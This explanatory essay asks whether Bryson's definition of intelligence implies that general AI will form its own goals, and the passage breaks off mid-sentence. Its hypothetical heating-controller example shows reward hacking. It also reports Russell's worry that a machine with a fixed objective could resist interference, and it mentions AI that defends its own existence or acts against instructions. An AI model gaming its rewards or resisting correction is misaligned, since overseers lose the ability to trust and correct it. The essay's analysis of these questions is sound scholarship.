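# Does defining intelligence as doing the right thing at the right time imply that general AI will form its own goals?

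## Where does the definition come from, and what argument is built on it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people or animals do them. For decades, its admirers and critics have wondered whether a machine that became good at enough things would also develop goals, and whether those would be the goals its makers intended. The answer depends partly on how one defines intelligence. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin with degrees in psychology and AI, defines it as doing the right thing at the right time. At first sight, this unusually short definition leaves out goals altogether.

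Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "the capacity to do the right thing at the right time", which she explains as the ability to "respond to the opportunities and challenges presented by a context". She was writing for lawyers and regulators and deliberately kept the definition plain. In her view, people who want to escape regulation or responsibility complicate it with sentience, consciousness and intentionality. A definition that omits these lets a regulator discuss what a machine does without first deciding whether it has an inner life. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson said she had picked the definition "somewhat arbitrarily out of the available definitions", having learned it both as a psychology undergraduate and in her first AI degree.

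Bryson gives a slightly earlier and fuller version of the definition in *The Past Decade and Future of AI’s Impact on Society*. There she adds that the context must be one where doing nothing "would be worse". To qualify as intelligent, a system must be able to perceive contexts for action, to act, and to associate the contexts with the actions. A plant that turns towards the light qualifies, and so does a thermostat. Bryson reserves the word "cognitive" for systems that can modify their own intelligence by learning, which plants and mechanical thermostats cannot do.

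Bryson's definition of intelligence is easy to meet. If even a thermostat is intelligent, then intelligence does not require a system to choose its own goals, since a thermostat does not choose the temperature it is set to. An argument from this definition to machines with goals of their own therefore needs a further premise.

The words "at the right time" matter because, for Bryson, intelligence is a kind of computation, and computation is a physical process that transforms information and uses time, space and energy. Doubling the number of computers cuts the time for a job by a little less than half, because splitting the work and recombining the results takes extra work. Since these resources are limited, nobody can think of everything before acting. For example, a self-driving car that works out the perfect manoeuvre two seconds after a collision has not done the right thing.

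Little can be worked out from scratch at the moment of acting, so most intelligence depends on computation done earlier. Evolution has stored some of it in bodies, and organisms tend to perceive only what they are equipped to exploit. Through culture, people pass on inventions that are useful enough to justify the effort. Machine learning, in which a program extracts regularities from data, draws on what people have already found out and reproduces their prejudices along with their knowledge. In Bryson's example, data about jobs will show that most programmers are men, but the data alone cannot show that a society has at least implicitly agreed to change this. A system can therefore inherit a great deal of competence from the past and still lack information about what people now want done with it.

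### What the older definition required

Bryson credits her definition to George John Romanes, a naturalist and protégé of Charles Darwin who published *Animal Intelligence* in 1882, but the link is less direct than her citation suggests. In the earlier essay, she gives her sources as a 1984 AI textbook by Winston and a 2000 work by Barrows, which attributes the definition to Romanes. Romanes's own wording is quite different. He defines "reason or intelligence" as the faculty concerned in "the intentional adaptation of means to ends". He adds that it implies "conscious knowledge of the relation between means employed and ends attained", and that an animal may exercise it in circumstances new to both itself and its species.

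Romanes needed all these clauses because he was sorting behaviour into kinds. A reflex, such as drawing the foot away from a pinch, involves no mind, and he compared it to a machine that makes the same movement whenever its operator touches the right spring. Instinct adds consciousness, but the animal need not know how its action serves the end, and every member of the species acts in much the same way. Intelligence requires that knowledge, and it appears when inherited routine is not enough. Romanes looked for learning from individual experience as evidence of mind. A dog that has learned to leave meat alone until it hears a certain word is not acting by reflex, though a hungry dog that simply eats the meat may be. He still applied the label broadly, and would call an oyster intelligent if it profited by experience.

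The modern wording omits most of this. Bryson replaces Romanes's ends with "the right thing", requires neither intention nor conscious knowledge, and doesn't mention novel circumstances. A thermostat, which for Romanes would have been a fair example of something unintelligent, now counts as a simple case of intelligence.

Dropping the word "ends" changes less than it might seem to, though. Romanes took intelligence to be the fitting of means to ends, and did not require it to supply the ends; his dog wanted the meat before the lessons began. Bryson's "right" still depends on a standard of rightness, meaning whatever settles which action counts as the right one, whether that is a reward, an instruction, a set of examples, a bodily need or a moral truth. Her gloss depends on such a standard as well. Rain is an opportunity for a farmer but a challenge for a roofer, and doing nothing can be "worse"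 only on some ranking of possible outcomes, which the definition presupposes but does not specify.

Long before Bryson left consciousness out of the definition, Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British philosopher and psychologist, objected to Romanes's definitions, which required it, in the journal *Mind* in 1886. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich recount in *Building a science of animal minds* that Morgan thought observers mixed what they saw with what they inferred. One report that Romanes had collected described an orangutan untying three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key. The witness saw the ape untie the knots but inferred that it recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires", which another witness might not have done. Consciousness does not show in behaviour, so a definition that required it could not be applied in practice. Morgan proposed to call actions intelligent when an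 individual performs them "in special adaptation to special circumstances", and to leave motives aside as beyond the reach of science for the time being.

Romanes objected that the same doubts would rule out a science of the human mind. Morgan later came to agree with him in part. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich show that by 1890–91 he was again saying that consciousness invariably accompanies intelligent action, though he now separated intelligence, which can work by association alone, from reason, which needs concepts. He still thought Romanes's formula ambiguous when he wrote Encyclopædia Britannica's *Intelligence in Animals* (1911). A dog that lifts a latch and walks out through the gate, for example, uses a means to reach an end, but it need not think of the latch as a means.

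The same article describes a test that bears on generality. Alexander Hill taught a fox terrier to open the side door of a large box by lifting a latch, and rewarded it each time with biscuit from the hand, never with anything inside the box. Hill then put a warm chop-bone in the box, left the box in a courtyard with nobody near, and watched from a window. The terrier did not immediately use the trick it knew so well. Morgan concluded that the dog had not recognized that lifting the latch was what mattered in both situations. A single case proves little about dogs, but it shows how an animal can reliably do the right thing in the setting where it learned to do it and fail in a new one.

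Bryson's definition is much closer to Morgan's 1886 proposal than to the text she cites. Both have the advantage that an observer can apply them by watching what a system does, but seeing that its behaviour suits the circumstances is not enough to determine what goal, if any, it had.

### Goals, rewards and a cold house

A goal is a state or outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. For a household heating controller, it might be a house at 20 degrees by seven in the morning. Lighting the boiler at half past five is then a subgoal, or instrumental goal, which the controller pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. The warm house is the controller's final goal, if it has one, because the controller has no further goal that the warm house serves. For the owner, the warm house may only be a means to keeping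 a baby comfortable.

A reward is a number that scores behaviour, which engineers use to train a system or measure its success. They might give the controller a point for every hour within one degree of the target, subtract points for gas burned, and let a learning program adjust the settings until the score rises. A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The owner's might give 10 to a warm house with a small bill, 6 to a warm house with a large bill, and 0 to a cold house. Both rewards and utilities are numbers, and people often confuse them, but a system can earn a high reward while producing an outcome with low utility. If the controller learned to heat only the corner where the thermometer hangs, it would earn nearly full reward while the rest of the house stayed cold, an outcome with a utility of 0 for the owner.

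General AI here means an AI system that performs well across a wide range of tasks and situations, including new ones. It doesn't have to resemble a human being or be able to learn everything. Bryson points out that people use the more familiar label, artificial general intelligence, both for AI that can learn anything without limit and for AI that is like a human, and that these cannot be the same thing because human intelligence has marked limits.

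Suppose the owner now puts a general AI in charge of the whole house and goes away for two weeks, telling it to keep the place warm and the bills low. On the third night, the boiler fails in a hard frost, and the pipes will freeze by morning. The owner is on a plane, and the instructions didn't mention pipes or plumbers. The system can drain the water, call an emergency plumber at the owner's expense, or wait for the plane to land. By Bryson's definition, an intelligent system chooses the right option and carries it out before the pipes burst.

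### The argument from competence to goals

Cases like this one invite the thought that enough competence must bring goals with it. The argument can be put in six steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to do the right thing at the right time.
2. A general AI has this capacity even in situations that nobody foresaw.
3. Nobody can have told the system what the right thing is in a situation that nobody foresaw.
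4. So in such a situation the system must decide for itself what the right thing is.
5. A system that decides for itself what the right thing is has goals of its own.
6. So a general AI has goals of its own.

This argument is a reconstruction, and only the opening line is Bryson's. She would reject the conclusion, because Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2025) hold in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that a human being always chooses a machine's ends, however much freedom the machine has over the means. But she does report a similar argument from some people, who say that today's machines lack ambition because they are not yet general enough. That explanation assumes that generality would produce ambition, and steps 2 to 5 give one possible reason why it might.

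Step 1 is a definition, so it can be useful or awkward but hardly false, though the rest of the argument depends on it. If step 1 used Romanes's definition, the conclusion would be easy to reach, because intentional adaptation already includes an intention. The dispute would then be about whether any machine, however capable, deserved to be called intelligent. Under Bryson's less demanding definition, a machine easily counts as intelligent, but that doesn't establish that it will form its own goals.

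Step 2 follows from the meaning of "general AI", as long as the term isn't taken to mean success in every situation, which would take too much computation. The argument requires only that the system handle some unforeseen situations well. This step reintroduces Romanes's novel circumstances, which Bryson's wording had left out.

The claim that nobody can have told the system what is right is doubtful, because giving it a standard from which it can work out the right action may also count as telling. The owner never said "if the boiler fails in a frost, call a plumber", but did say roughly what the heating was for, and a system trained on a large body of human writing has probably learned that burst pipes are bad. If this counts as telling, people routinely tell machines what to do in situations they didn't foresee. Even a thermostat follows its setting in weather its maker never imagined.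 A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a standard doesn't settle every case. Keeping the house warm conflicts with keeping bills low once a plumber has to be paid, and the owner didn't say how much it is worth spending to save the kitchen ceiling, so something still has to weigh these aims against each other.

The meaning of "decide for itself" is just as open to doubt. A taxi driver decides which streets to take to a destination the passenger has chosen. In a similarly weak sense, the house system decides for itself if it works out, without help, which action best meets a standard someone else set. In a stronger sense, it decides for itself only if it sets the standard. Steps 1 to 3 seem to support the weaker sense, but step 5 seems plausible only in the stronger one. It is harder to say whether deciding in the weaker sense becomes deciding in the stronger sense when the given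 standard no longer settles what to do.

Step 5 has other problems. A decision is a single event, whereas a goal organises behaviour over time, so a system might settle each emergency as it came without forming a lasting goal. A goal might also not be the system's own. If the system calls the plumber, it has ranked dry ceilings above a low bill that night. That ranking may be its best reconstruction of the owner's priorities, or training may have produced it without anyone asking for it, and an observer who saw only the phone call could not tell which.

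## Do definitions of intelligence say where a system's goals come from?

Whether calling the plumber was the right thing depends on what makes an action right, and people who define intelligence have answered that in at least four ways. An action may be right because it scores well by a standard that someone outside the system sets, such as the owner's wishes about warmth and money. It may be right because it serves goals the system already has. It may be right because it resembles what people did when they acted well in the past. Or it may be right regardless of what anyone wants or has done before. All four fit the wording of Bryson's definition, but they differ in how much the system has to contribute, and so in whether a very capable system would need its own goals.

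### A standard from outside

A widely used AI textbook has nearly the same wording as Bryson. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call an agent rational if it "does the right thing", where an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. As a first approximation, they take the right action to be the one that will make the agent most successful, which leaves open how and when to judge success. Later editions use a performance measure to judge success, scoring the states of the world that result from the agent's actions. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on the chapter, lists four things that determine what is rational at any moment, none of them a goal the agent formed itself: the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions available to it, and everything it has perceived so far.

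In the textbook, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perceptions and learning rather than on its designer's knowledge. An autonomous vacuum cleaner in this sense would learn where dirt collects, but it wouldn't change its goal to dusting. In the textbook's design for a learning agent, a component called the critic gives the rest of the system feedback on the agent's performance, judged against a standard that must stay fixed. The agent may also have a utility function, which the notes describe as an internalised copy of the performance measure. Choosing actions by this function is rational only as long as it agrees with the performance measure.

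Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this picture into an equation. They began with definitions from psychologists and reduced them to one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then needed some way to inform an agent of its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would work only for agents that understand language, which excludes dogs. So they used a reward, which reaches the agent along with everything else it perceives, much as Hill's biscuits showed the fox terrier what he wanted from it. The agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

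Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in the light of the same history.
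- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. A description of 10 bits gives a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for more.
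- Σ (sigma) means "add up the terms", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for a goal that the agent brings with it. Success in each environment depends on when that environment gives reward, so they describe the goal as "implicitly defined by the environment". They grant that in a narrow sense the agent's goal never changes, since it is always to collect reward, just as a dog in training always wants the treat, but the environment can reward any behavior.

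A small example shows how having a preference of its own affects an agent's score. Suppose two environments have equally long shortest descriptions, so both have the same weight, w. In each, the agent sees a lamp and then opens one of two doors, once. In one environment the lamp is red and the left door gives a reward of 1. In the other the lamp is green and the right door gives a reward of 1. The wrong door gives nothing. An agent that always prefers the left door scores w × 1 + w × 0 = w across the pair, while an agent that goes left on red and right on green scores 2w. An agent that tosses a coin can expect half of w from each environment, or w in total, so always preferring the left door scores no better here than choosing at random.

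The example favours the agent that reads the lamp, because its colour code happens to be correct. With two more environments of equal weight, in which red goes with the right door and green with the left, that advantage disappears. The lamp reader and the agent that prefers the left door now both score 2w out of a possible 4w. If each environment lasts a hundred rounds, with a reward of 0.01 for every correct door, a third agent can do better by learning. It starts with the left door but switches for good if the first round brings no reward. It scores 1 in the two environments where the left door is correct and 0.99 in the other two, for a total of 3.98w, while the other agents still score 2w each. The third agent does best because it has no fixed idea of which door is right and uses the reward to find out.

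Legg and Hutter's example of a one-sided agent is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It would get a very high V in the environment that consists of chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would score little anywhere else. A crude learner that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would be more intelligent by this measure. No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined in earlier work. AIXI considers every environment it might be in, weighing each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, works through all the ways the future might go, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, since no program can calculate K in general, but it shows that perfection under this measure means unlimited skill at meeting a standard of success that comes entirely from outside the agent.

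"Right" here means right given the available evidence. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note for every yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun without warning and shoots. Yes was still the intelligent answer, even though a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

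The equation still allows an agent to have its own goals. Legg and Hutter put no limits on what happens inside an agent, so a system that prefers left doors could get the top score if it ignored that preference whenever following it would reduce its reward. They also accept that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, though nobody could observe or use its intelligence.

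The measure has well-known weaknesses too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100. It also objects that K depends on the choice of a reference machine, the computer used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable machines changes K by only a small constant. But K is in an exponent, so a change of just ten bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. On a machine that gave short descriptions to environments where the left door gives the reward, an agent that always goes left would get a high score. Part of the standard of rightness therefore also comes from whoever picks the machine, not from the agent.

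### Whose goals?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Exercising that ability requires a goal, so on this reading an intelligent system at work always has one. But the definition leaves open where the goal comes from. The planning programs McCarthy describes receive a statement of a goal as input, along with general facts about the world and facts about the particular situation, and work out from these what to do.

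Some systems contain almost none of the goal they serve. McCarthy describes MYCIN, a program from 1974 that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. Within its limits, it did better than medical students or practising doctors. But it represented only bacteria, symptoms and treatments. It had no way to represent patients, death or recovery, and so no way to represent the goal that made its advice good, which was for the patient to get well. The doctors supplied that goal, along with the common sense to notice when the advice didn't apply.

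Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter, also called *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, treats an agent as acting intelligently when its actions suit its circumstances, its goals and its limits of perception and computation. The agent should also be flexible when goals change. That could describe a system that revises its own goals, but it equally describes one that adopts the goals it is given. If the owner of the house says that money no longer matters, a flexible system starts serving the new priority. A system attached to a goal of its own might adapt less easily.

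Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, is more explicit about where goals come in. He divides intelligence into three levels. An agent has the lowest level, immediate intelligence, if it chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals, where "goal" includes rewards, norms and missions. The next level adds lifelong learning. The highest adds many features found in people, including generality, feelings, language and purposefulness. He calls an agent general if it can work appropriately on a broad range of goals, and purposeful if it has aims that "truly matter" to it, though he leaves unclear what would make anything truly matter to a machine. Agents at the lowest level therefore have goals without being general, and he lists generality and purposefulness as separate features without deriving either from the other.

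If "right" means right by the system's own goals, then a system that does the right thing has its own goals, but only because the definition assumes it does. The argument from competence to goals then reaches its conclusion only in a weak sense, in which a goal is a system's own if the system pursues it. According to the AI researcher Richard Sutton, whether a system has a goal even in this sense depends on whether an observer finds it useful to describe the system that way. This definition gives no reason to think that the system formed the goal, or that a more capable system would form more goals.

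Stuart Russell, the first author of the 1995 textbook, now thinks the field made a mistake by defining a machine's intelligence in terms of "its" objectives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes this as the standard model of AI, in which a machine is more intelligent the better its actions are likely to serve its objectives. In practice, people write the objectives and leave the rest to the machine. Russell considers the definition reasonable for humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but not for machines, which have no such entitlement. It is also dangerous, because people can rarely write down everything they want, and a capable machine with a fixed and incomplete objective could be expected to resist interference with it.

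Russell proposes that machines pursue human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. In the cold house, such a system would not know whether the owner would rather pay for a plumber or come home to drained pipes. It would have a reason to ask and, if no answer came, to choose something easily undone, such as draining the water. His proposal puts the standard of rightness even more firmly outside the machine. But it concerns what engineers should build, so it can't show that a machine built differently would never acquire objectives that nobody wrote.

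### Following examples

A proposal called Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI) defines all intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in past examples of right action, much as common-law courts often decide a new case by looking at what courts did in similar ones. According to the proposal, a system can do this without any final goal or utility function.

What "the same" means in a new situation is not obvious. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which nearly everyone continues with 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. ACI deals with such ties by Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts what they would produce next, so it strongly favours 10. The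 central formula of ACI is

P(R | AB) = M(AB | A)

A is the record of examples of right action, written as a string of symbols, and B is a possible continuation of that record, including what the system does next. R is the statement that B is the right thing to do. The left side is the probability that B is right, given the record and the continuation. M(AB | A) is the probability, according to Solomonoff induction, that a record beginning with A will continue with B. The more an action is expected to come next, the more likely it is to be right.

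Suppose the house system had a record of how careful householders handled a thousand winter emergencies. If the method gave a probability of 0.6 to a continuation in which somebody drains the pipes, 0.3 to one in which they call a plumber and 0.1 to one in which they wait, the system would drain the pipes. Nobody would have given it a reward or a target temperature. According to the proposal, it also wouldn't do ruinous harm in pursuit of anything, because the harm is part of B and ruinous continuations seldom follow from examples of acting well.

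The claim that ACI needs no final goal is partly sound. The calculation doesn't require the system to aim at a state of the world, and a system could follow precedents without any view about what they are for. But something has to determine what goes into the record, A. If A recorded a successful burglar's career, the same formula would recommend burglary. Under ACI, the record for living things comes from evolution, since organisms whose behaviour went fatally wrong left no descendants. That makes survival the standard for what is right, which is odd, because a cuckoo chick that tips its host's eggs out of the nest also comes from a long line of survivors. Bryson's example of the data about programmers raises the same difficulty for human records, because a system that continues a biased history will probably repeat the bias.

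Doing without a utility function is also less of a change than it sounds. The formula scores every course of action, and a system that always takes the highest-scoring one is maximising something, even if it is faithfulness to precedent rather than warmth or money.

Goals can also enter a system through prediction. The shortest program that reproduces a thousand householders' decisions probably includes the aim behind most of them, dry floors at a modest price, and derives the decisions from that instead of listing each one. To predict what comes next in an unfamiliar frost, the system would then have to calculate what somebody with that aim would do. The predictor would contain an aim that came from the people in the record, and that aim would shape what the system did. This doesn't make the aim the system's own, since a detective can predict a theft without wanting the jewels. Unlike the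 detective, though, a system built on ACI carries out the actions it predicts.

The assurance about ruinous harm is weaker in the very cases that matter for general AI. Examples of ordinary people acting well give little guidance on how to use abilities that no person has had, so the prediction in those cases depends on which short program happens to extend the record. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so a real system would also depend on an approximation of it. ACI shows that one can describe flexible, competent behaviour without first assigning a goal, which counts against any claim that goals follow from the definition alone.

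### Judging the ends themselves

On all these accounts, a system could be highly intelligent in the service of something pointless. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call this assumption the instrumentality thesis. It holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and that being good at achieving ends is quite different from being good at judging which are worth having. They regard the thesis as a choice that reflects people's values, which AI researchers often make without defending it. One could instead count the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence. An agent with that ability could form its own view of a goal it was assigned, and of whether and how to resist it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon likewise distinguish intelligence about means from a wider kind that also covers ends.

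The wider conception is very old. In a passage on courage in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle praises the person who stands firm "for the right end, in the right way, at the right time" (quoted by Sparks and Wright, 2023, in *Human-centered AI*). Bryson's definition keeps the timing but does not mention the end separately. Russell cites Aristotle as an early source of the standard model, because Aristotle also wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for instance, does not deliberate about whether to heal.

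Sparks and Wright think that Russell has misread the remark. On their account, Aristotle's deliberation is more an attempt to see what achieving the end well would consist of than a search for something that will cause a result. They compare it with geometry, where someone who wants to draw a square inside a circle must find steps that are themselves proper constructions. The doctor's end is good health and the orator's is good persuasion, so an orator who wins by lying has not achieved the orator's end. Practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for excellence in this kind of reasoning, therefore can't serve a bad end. This reading is a clear alternative to the textbook view, though Sparks and Wright don't present it as definitive.

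Sparks and Wright give the example of Ebenezer, who works without rest for money, neglects everyone around him, and has perfectly consistent preferences. An assistant following Russell would check that Ebenezer really did prefer this life and, finding no mistake, help him get richer. An assistant following Aristotle would treat his true objective as wealth in the right amount, compatible with the rest of a good life. Sparks and Wright admit that this is uncomfortable, since it credits Ebenezer with an aim he plainly rejects. The Aristotelian approach also requires the assistant to have some view of what a good life contains.

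Having such a view may not amount to forming a goal. A dog show judge can rank the dogs without wanting one. Similarly, the house system might conclude that its owner's thermostat setting was too low for a baby, say so, and still keep the house at that setting. One of Sparks and Wright's examples is Sherlock, an unwilling addict who knows he should stop taking the drug but keeps taking it. If a person can judge an end to be good and fail to pursue it, presumably a machine can too, without necessarily feeling torn.

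Bryson's definition closes some of this gap, because it concerns doing the right thing and not merely recognising it. If "right" means right without qualification, a system that kept the baby cold because it was told to would have failed, however accurate its opinion. To succeed reliably, it would need good ends and would have to act on them, even against instructions. This reading most favours the argument from competence to goals, but it still doesn't show that general AI will form its own goals, for two reasons. First, a system might do the right thing without judging ends at all if the people who chose its ends had always chosen well, although that becomes less likely the more situations it meets that they didn't foresee. Second, if there is a truth about which ends are good, the system discovers its ends rather than inventing them. They might still be its own, just as honesty can be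 a person's own value though other people thought of it first.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, hold that a machine that fails to do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however skilled it may be at satisfying human preferences. They think machines should assess for themselves which ends are good. But they don't ask for autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, which requires a kind of freedom that Kant thought people had and that machines may never have. On their view, a system can respond to reasons for adopting an end without that freedom.

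Under this demanding definition, a system that cured diseases, ran companies and proved theorems at its users' direction, with no concern for whether the work was worthwhile, would not count as intelligent. Most people would still call it general AI. The definition makes judging ends a condition for being called intelligent, but it leaves open whether an extremely capable system would judge ends.

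### What counts as general AI

Adding "general" to "intelligence" does little to explain where a system's goals come from, because the main definitions of general AI mostly measure performance at tasks that other people set. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed. Goals appear under reasoning, where one of the five components is planning, "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal", which tests whether an AI can work out how to reach a goal, not whether it can choose one.

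*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that definitions of this family adapt tests designed for people to machines. The test's designers choose the questions, and a candidate who answers them well scores well whether or not they care about the answers. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the part closest to lasting goals is long-term memory, on which they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of zero in 2025. Stable memory would let a system keep an aim from one week to the next. But one of the skills they list under long-term memory is remembering a particular user's rules, preferences and corrections and applying them unprompted, which serves the user's aims rather than the system's own.

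Hendrycks and colleagues also define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence. Under these definitions, an AI could score 100% on their AGI scale and do none of this. The two might still occur together in practice, and people who expect capable systems to seek resources and protect themselves argue that one would tend to lead to the other. They need evidence or a further argument for that claim, because this definition of AGI doesn't include seeking resources or self-protection.

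The AI laboratories' best-known definitions put more weight on useful work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This mentions autonomy but not goals. Autonomous work can serve someone else's goals, as when a nurse on a night shift works unsupervised for hours towards aims the hospital set, and work generally has economic value because somebody else wants it done. Google DeepMind researchers proposed the "Levels of AGI" framework in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it as grading systems by depth, meaning performance at particular tasks, and breadth, meaning the range of tasks. The framework defines AGI by what a system can do and leaves out the processes inside it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook,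 put more emphasis on obedience. Their rough definition of AGI, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report it, requires a system to be instructable.

Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's "Modern Turing Test", from 2023, would give a system more freedom than any of these. The system receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1,000,000. It would have to choose a business, find suppliers and customers, and drop plans that weren't working, without anyone telling it to. But the examiner would still set the goal of making $1,000,000 before the test began.

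## What would count as an AI having a goal of its own?

Suppose a system taking Suleyman and Bhaskar's test decided to sell umbrellas online. For months it would order stock, answer complaints and check the weather forecast, although nobody had mentioned umbrellas. Running a good umbrella shop would seem to be its goal, and in some sense its own, even though the shop served the target the examiner had set. To say in which sense, we first need to know what it is to have a goal, and then what makes a goal the system's own. Philosophers disagree about the first question, and people call a goal a system's "own" in at least five senses.

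### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from its materials and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will do what its maker built it to do, so an alarm clock will ring at the set time. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. People take the intentional stance when they play chess against a computer. Calculating its next move from the circuits would take far too long. Assuming that the computer wants to save its queen gives a quick and usually correct answer. For Dennett, the success of such predictions is what justifies talk of beliefs and desires.

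Richard Sutton used this idea to fill a gap in McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which mentions achieving goals but gives no way to tell whether a system has any. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), he counts something as a goal-achieving system if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". Someone who lives with a thermostat understands it best by its outcome, a steady temperature, while a technician repairing it needs to know about the switch and the wiring. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which gives Dennett's idea a mathematical form, also treats goals as an optional way of describing a system.

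By this standard, a general AI would almost certainly have goals. Few of the people working with it would understand its mechanisms, and most would find it easier to predict its behavior from the goals it seemed to have. But whether it met the standard would then depend on their ignorance as well as on the AI itself.

The standard may also be too easy to meet. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that anything with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a reward that is always zero fits any behaviour, because every action earns the same reward. The standard therefore needs a further principle to separate goals that explain behaviour from those that only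 redescribe it.

Abel and colleagues start from an account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and others, which requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal or norm, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by whoever applies it. Whether a thermostat seems adaptive, for example, depends on whether we look at its output, which changes as the room cools, or its rule, which stays the same all winter. Similarly, when a person feels their way with a stick, we can draw the boundary to include the stick or leave it out. Where we draw the boundary could matter a great deal for an AI. If a language model keeps notes, one of which records a long-term aim, the model and its notes together have a lasting goal that the model alone may lack.

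Some philosophers want goals to depend less on the observer. On Sutton's wording, a thermostat would lose its goal for an owner who learned enough electronics, even though the thermostat itself hadn't changed. Tugby (2024), a philosopher at Durham University, argues for a realist account and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a disposition, or power, of the system itself. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a heat-seeking missile would turn towards its target wherever the target went, whether or not anyone found it useful to think of the missile as having a goal.

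### Looking inside

Another way to make goals less dependent on the observer is to look for them inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine language models' internal representations and dispositions to act to assess whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Applied to goals, this approach suggests that a system has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and steers its behaviour towards that outcome. A rock rolling down a hill fails this test because nothing in it represents the bottom of the hill. A stricter version also requires the system to search through possible plans for ones that score well by an objective it explicitly represents, which would exclude the thermostat as well. But nobody can say clearly what would count as explicitly representing an objective, even in a human brain.

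Examining a model's internal activity can help explain its mistakes. A wrong move may mean that the model has no goal or that it has a bad map of its surroundings, and an observer who sees only the move can't tell which. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, trained small classifiers to decode a map from the internal activity of a language model that was crossing a grid to a goal square. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests a bad map. But finding a map in the model's activity doesn't show that the map affects its moves. When the researchers edited that activity as if the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, so the causal link remains unproven.

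Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to desires or intentions are too fragile unless they are grounded in behaviour. They have a point, because a pattern that encodes a square's position could represent a destination, a landmark or a danger, and only the system's behaviour towards the square shows which.

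Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, breaks goal-directedness down into abilities. In Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, Daniel Filan compares the abilities on Ngo's list to sliders, each of which can be high or low:

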